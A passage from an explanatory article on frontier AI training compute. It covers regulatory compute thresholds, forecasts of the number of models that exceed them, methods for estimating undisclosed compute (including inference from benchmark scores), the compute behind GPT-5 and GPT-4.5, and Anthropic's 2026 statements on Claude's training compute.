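| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. In the central case, that size grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and the largest run needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below the largest model's much as it had been since 2010. The forecast's ranges come from a pessimistic scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster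 stalls at $30 billion, and an optimistic one, in which it reaches $1 trillion.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from all the computing power available for AI. They assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of Dean's 3.4 and the 6.3 they calculated from Epoch's notable models. They allotted 30 to 40% of this computing power to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their ranges are 90% intervals.

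The forecasts are compatible, since steady exponential growth between Epoch's two central figures would give about 120 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. Both projections depend on the same notable-models data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Because those data omit many smaller models, the counts for 10²⁵ will become less complete as that threshold falls further behind the frontier.

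The number of regulated models could differ from both forecasts. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, while a regulator might count them separately. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China. They also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far more stable workload for a regulator. But it would release older models from oversight when a larger one appeared, even if they had become no safer.

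### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted" and the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that covers the most capable models today will miss equally capable ones later. Hooker also pointed to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Letting a model reason for longer, or choosing the best of many answers, can make it more capable without further training.

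Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They argue that a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Compute suits this first step because it is inexpensive to measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who usually can't afford enough compute to reach it. Capability tests track risk better, but developers can't run them on a model before training it.

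This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an unnecessary evaluation does limited harm. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never sends them for testing. Heim and Koessler themselves report that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ while staying under both the EU and US thresholds.

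*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches duties to inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, though a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to make good use of most of it. Counting inference compute toward a threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer cannot know when training begins.

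## Estimating training compute that companies do not disclose

Laws can require developers to tell regulators how much compute they used, but the public record depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI did not disclose the hardware or training time for GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023, so Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on secondhand reports of both.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the main inputs as around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, based on leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the cluster could have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days at full speed. Epoch's figure implies a utilization of about a third. Varying the utilization from 30 to 50% and the duration from 90 to 100 days keeps the result between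 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the leak is right, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two. It is graded Speculative because the leak itself is in doubt.

### What the confidence grades mean for a trend

Speculative is the lowest of Epoch's three grades, each of which stands for a 90% range around the estimate. The last column converts that range into time, at growth of 5 times a year:

| Grade | Range either way | Typical case | Equivalent growth |
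|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reports everything except utilization | 8 months |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | The number format is also missing | 17 months |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Hardware and duration are themselves estimates | 26 months |

For GPT-4, the Speculative range runs from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-3's training compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so some compute figures are more certain than their grade suggests.

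A trend can be much more accurate than the estimates behind it if their errors are independent. Suppose 20 models appear at even intervals over five years while training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year. If every estimate were rated Speculative, a line fitted to them would usually give a yearly growth factor between about 3 and 8.5. If they were all rated Confident, the range would be about 4.2 to 5.9.

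Errors that the estimates share don't average out. If analysts' overestimates grew from nothing to threefold over five years, true growth of 4 times a year would look like 5 times a year. This is a risk when companies stop publishing, because analysts then have to use a different method for the newest models.

### Reading compute from benchmark scores

To infer a model's training compute from its performance, Epoch first collects models with known compute, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4, and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores as a function of compute. The curve is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, and flat again near the top, where few questions remain for them to get wrong. A simple version is

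score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives the compute that a score implies:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

Suppose a multiple-choice test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 10²⁴ FLOP and a steepness of 2. A model that scores 80% would have an implied training compute of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 95% the estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, and at 97% it is 3.9 × 10²⁵, so two extra percentage points near the ceiling almost double it. Epoch gets steadier results by combining many benchmarks. It also checks that the estimates remain reasonable when it leaves some scores out, and combines the estimates with what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

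The method's main weakness is that it estimates the compute the reference models would have needed to get the same scores, and adding more scores can't fix this. If a company's training methods are three times as efficient as those behind the reference models, the estimate will be about three times too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This excludes outdated methods, but it can't correct for an improvement that only the company in question has made.

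Using the estimates in some studies would also be circular. A study of how compute affects benchmark scores would recover the curves that Epoch had assumed. A study of algorithmic progress would have the same problem, since the method assumes that the unknown model is about as efficient as the known ones. The database records how Epoch made each estimate, so researchers can filter out the ones made this way, and Epoch advises them to do so for studies of compute and benchmarks.

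### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

Each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

The argument depends on post-training, the stage that follows the first large run on general data (pretraining). Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch estimated that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, spending on pretraining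 falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thought this would have taken too long, because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and good post-training data was scarce. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

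Epoch considered its conclusion very likely, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million figure is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the same article, which puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap between the two models than on its direction.

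Chip counts provide a separate check. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Using that many for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", in You's words, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have continued the hundredfold pattern, though it could still have used as much compute as GPT-4.5.

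Later evidence supports the claim about post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on Anthropic's internal capability index, 149 to 137.

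Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining compute, the two would be equal after eight months, and further growth on that scale would require a much larger total budget. New data centers were also about to supply more chips.

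OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but has not published their training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs, better data or better algorithms could have caused the faster fall, so it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

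### What counts as training compute

Even a company that wanted to publish one number would have to decide what to include. GPT-5's final training run, for example, was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Based on reporting by The Information, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The $200 million in Epoch's example would be 4% of the 2024 figure. Estimates that count only the final run, as is usual, therefore omit most of what a company spends on making its models.

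The Epoch database counts pretraining in a model's total compute, including the pretraining of any existing model the developer built on, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. It relies largely on developers' own descriptions to decide which training is fine-tuning. Mistakes in counting post-training barely changed the total when it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, but once the two use similar amounts, leaving one out cuts the total roughly in half.

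Generated training data is harder to account for. A company can use a large model to write text or solve problems and then train a smaller model on the results. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. If it does, a model trained with little compute could be assigned an enormous total, and the same compute would be counted in full for every model trained on that output. But leaving it out would let a company shift much of the work into a model it never releases. A similar question applies to AlphaGo Zero's simulated games.

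Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although chips work faster on less precise numbers. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double its FLOP on the same chips in the same time. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed-up at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Some of the coming growth in FLOP may therefore reflect a change of number format rather than an increase in hardware.

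### The missing models of 2026

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch was still Grok 4's, by then 14 months old. Transformer found estimates of xAI's largest run that ranged from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold each year from Epoch's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that September.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud were each trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter assumed that a company could devote 300 megawatts of chips to one run, which gives 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over three months at 40% utilization. This is an estimate of the compute a company could have used, and the actual amount may be very different. Josh You had expected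 no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

Our World in Data republishes Epoch's figures for a general audience. In its article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, dated December 7, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argue that AI companies should have to publish their models' training compute, which they already know. In a companion piece, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reports that half of notable models are missing from the organization's chart because researchers can't even estimate their compute. Companies have published no figures for any of the leading models, and almost none of those from the past year have even a rough outside estimate. Epoch's headline growth rate must therefore depend mostly on older models.

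Ritchie and colleagues want the figures because they would help show whether recent progress came mainly from compute or from better methods. If it came mainly from compute, shortages of chips and electricity could slow further progress, but if it came mainly from better methods, progress could continue much faster than new factories and power plants would allow. In a comment on Ritchie's article, a reader named Kevin Lacker objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new system. Companies could address much of this by stating which number format and stages of training they had counted.

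### Anthropic's upper limit

Three days before the Our World in Data article, Anthropic gave a partial answer through two of its co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, whose earlier work on scaling laws had helped to shape GPT-3. Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude.

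Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less, according to two Chinese news reports, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both reports attribute the figure to McCandlish's post, though some accounts credit Kaplan's article. backslashN adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

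McCandlish's statement puts an upper limit on the training compute of most of the year's models but doesn't identify them. Nesov pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the limit. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, assuming 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's post, Nesov switched to 16-bit numbers and reduced the assumed hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Each change halved the estimate, so together they cut it to a quarter.

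Epoch's few published views on Claude fit the disclosure better. In September 2025, Epoch listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the leading models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute (a threshold of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), and observed that the models with the most compute were often not the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so this doesn't test any estimate for the 2026 models, but Epoch had already noticed the pattern McCandlish described.

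The disclosure shows that estimates based on benchmark scores can be far too high. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 4. An analyst who used Grok 4 as a reference and assumed equal efficiency would have put those models above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least five times the actual figure.

Both men attribute the gains largely to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

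### Counting chips and companies

Epoch now tracks those larger totals too, with public datasets on chip sales, data centers and AI companies. Chips and buildings are harder to hide than training runs, and companies report their spending to investors. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending about tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half.

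Such totals set an upper limit on the size of a training run, as You's GPU count did for GPT-5. They can't be used to determine its actual size, because a company divides its chips among research, training and serving users, and changes that division over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but even a precise share for training would cover several models at once.

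A company's total spending is also much larger than the cost of training a single model. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost around $500 million. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spent in one quarter. Anthropic's budget could have covered a run of that size or one ten times larger.
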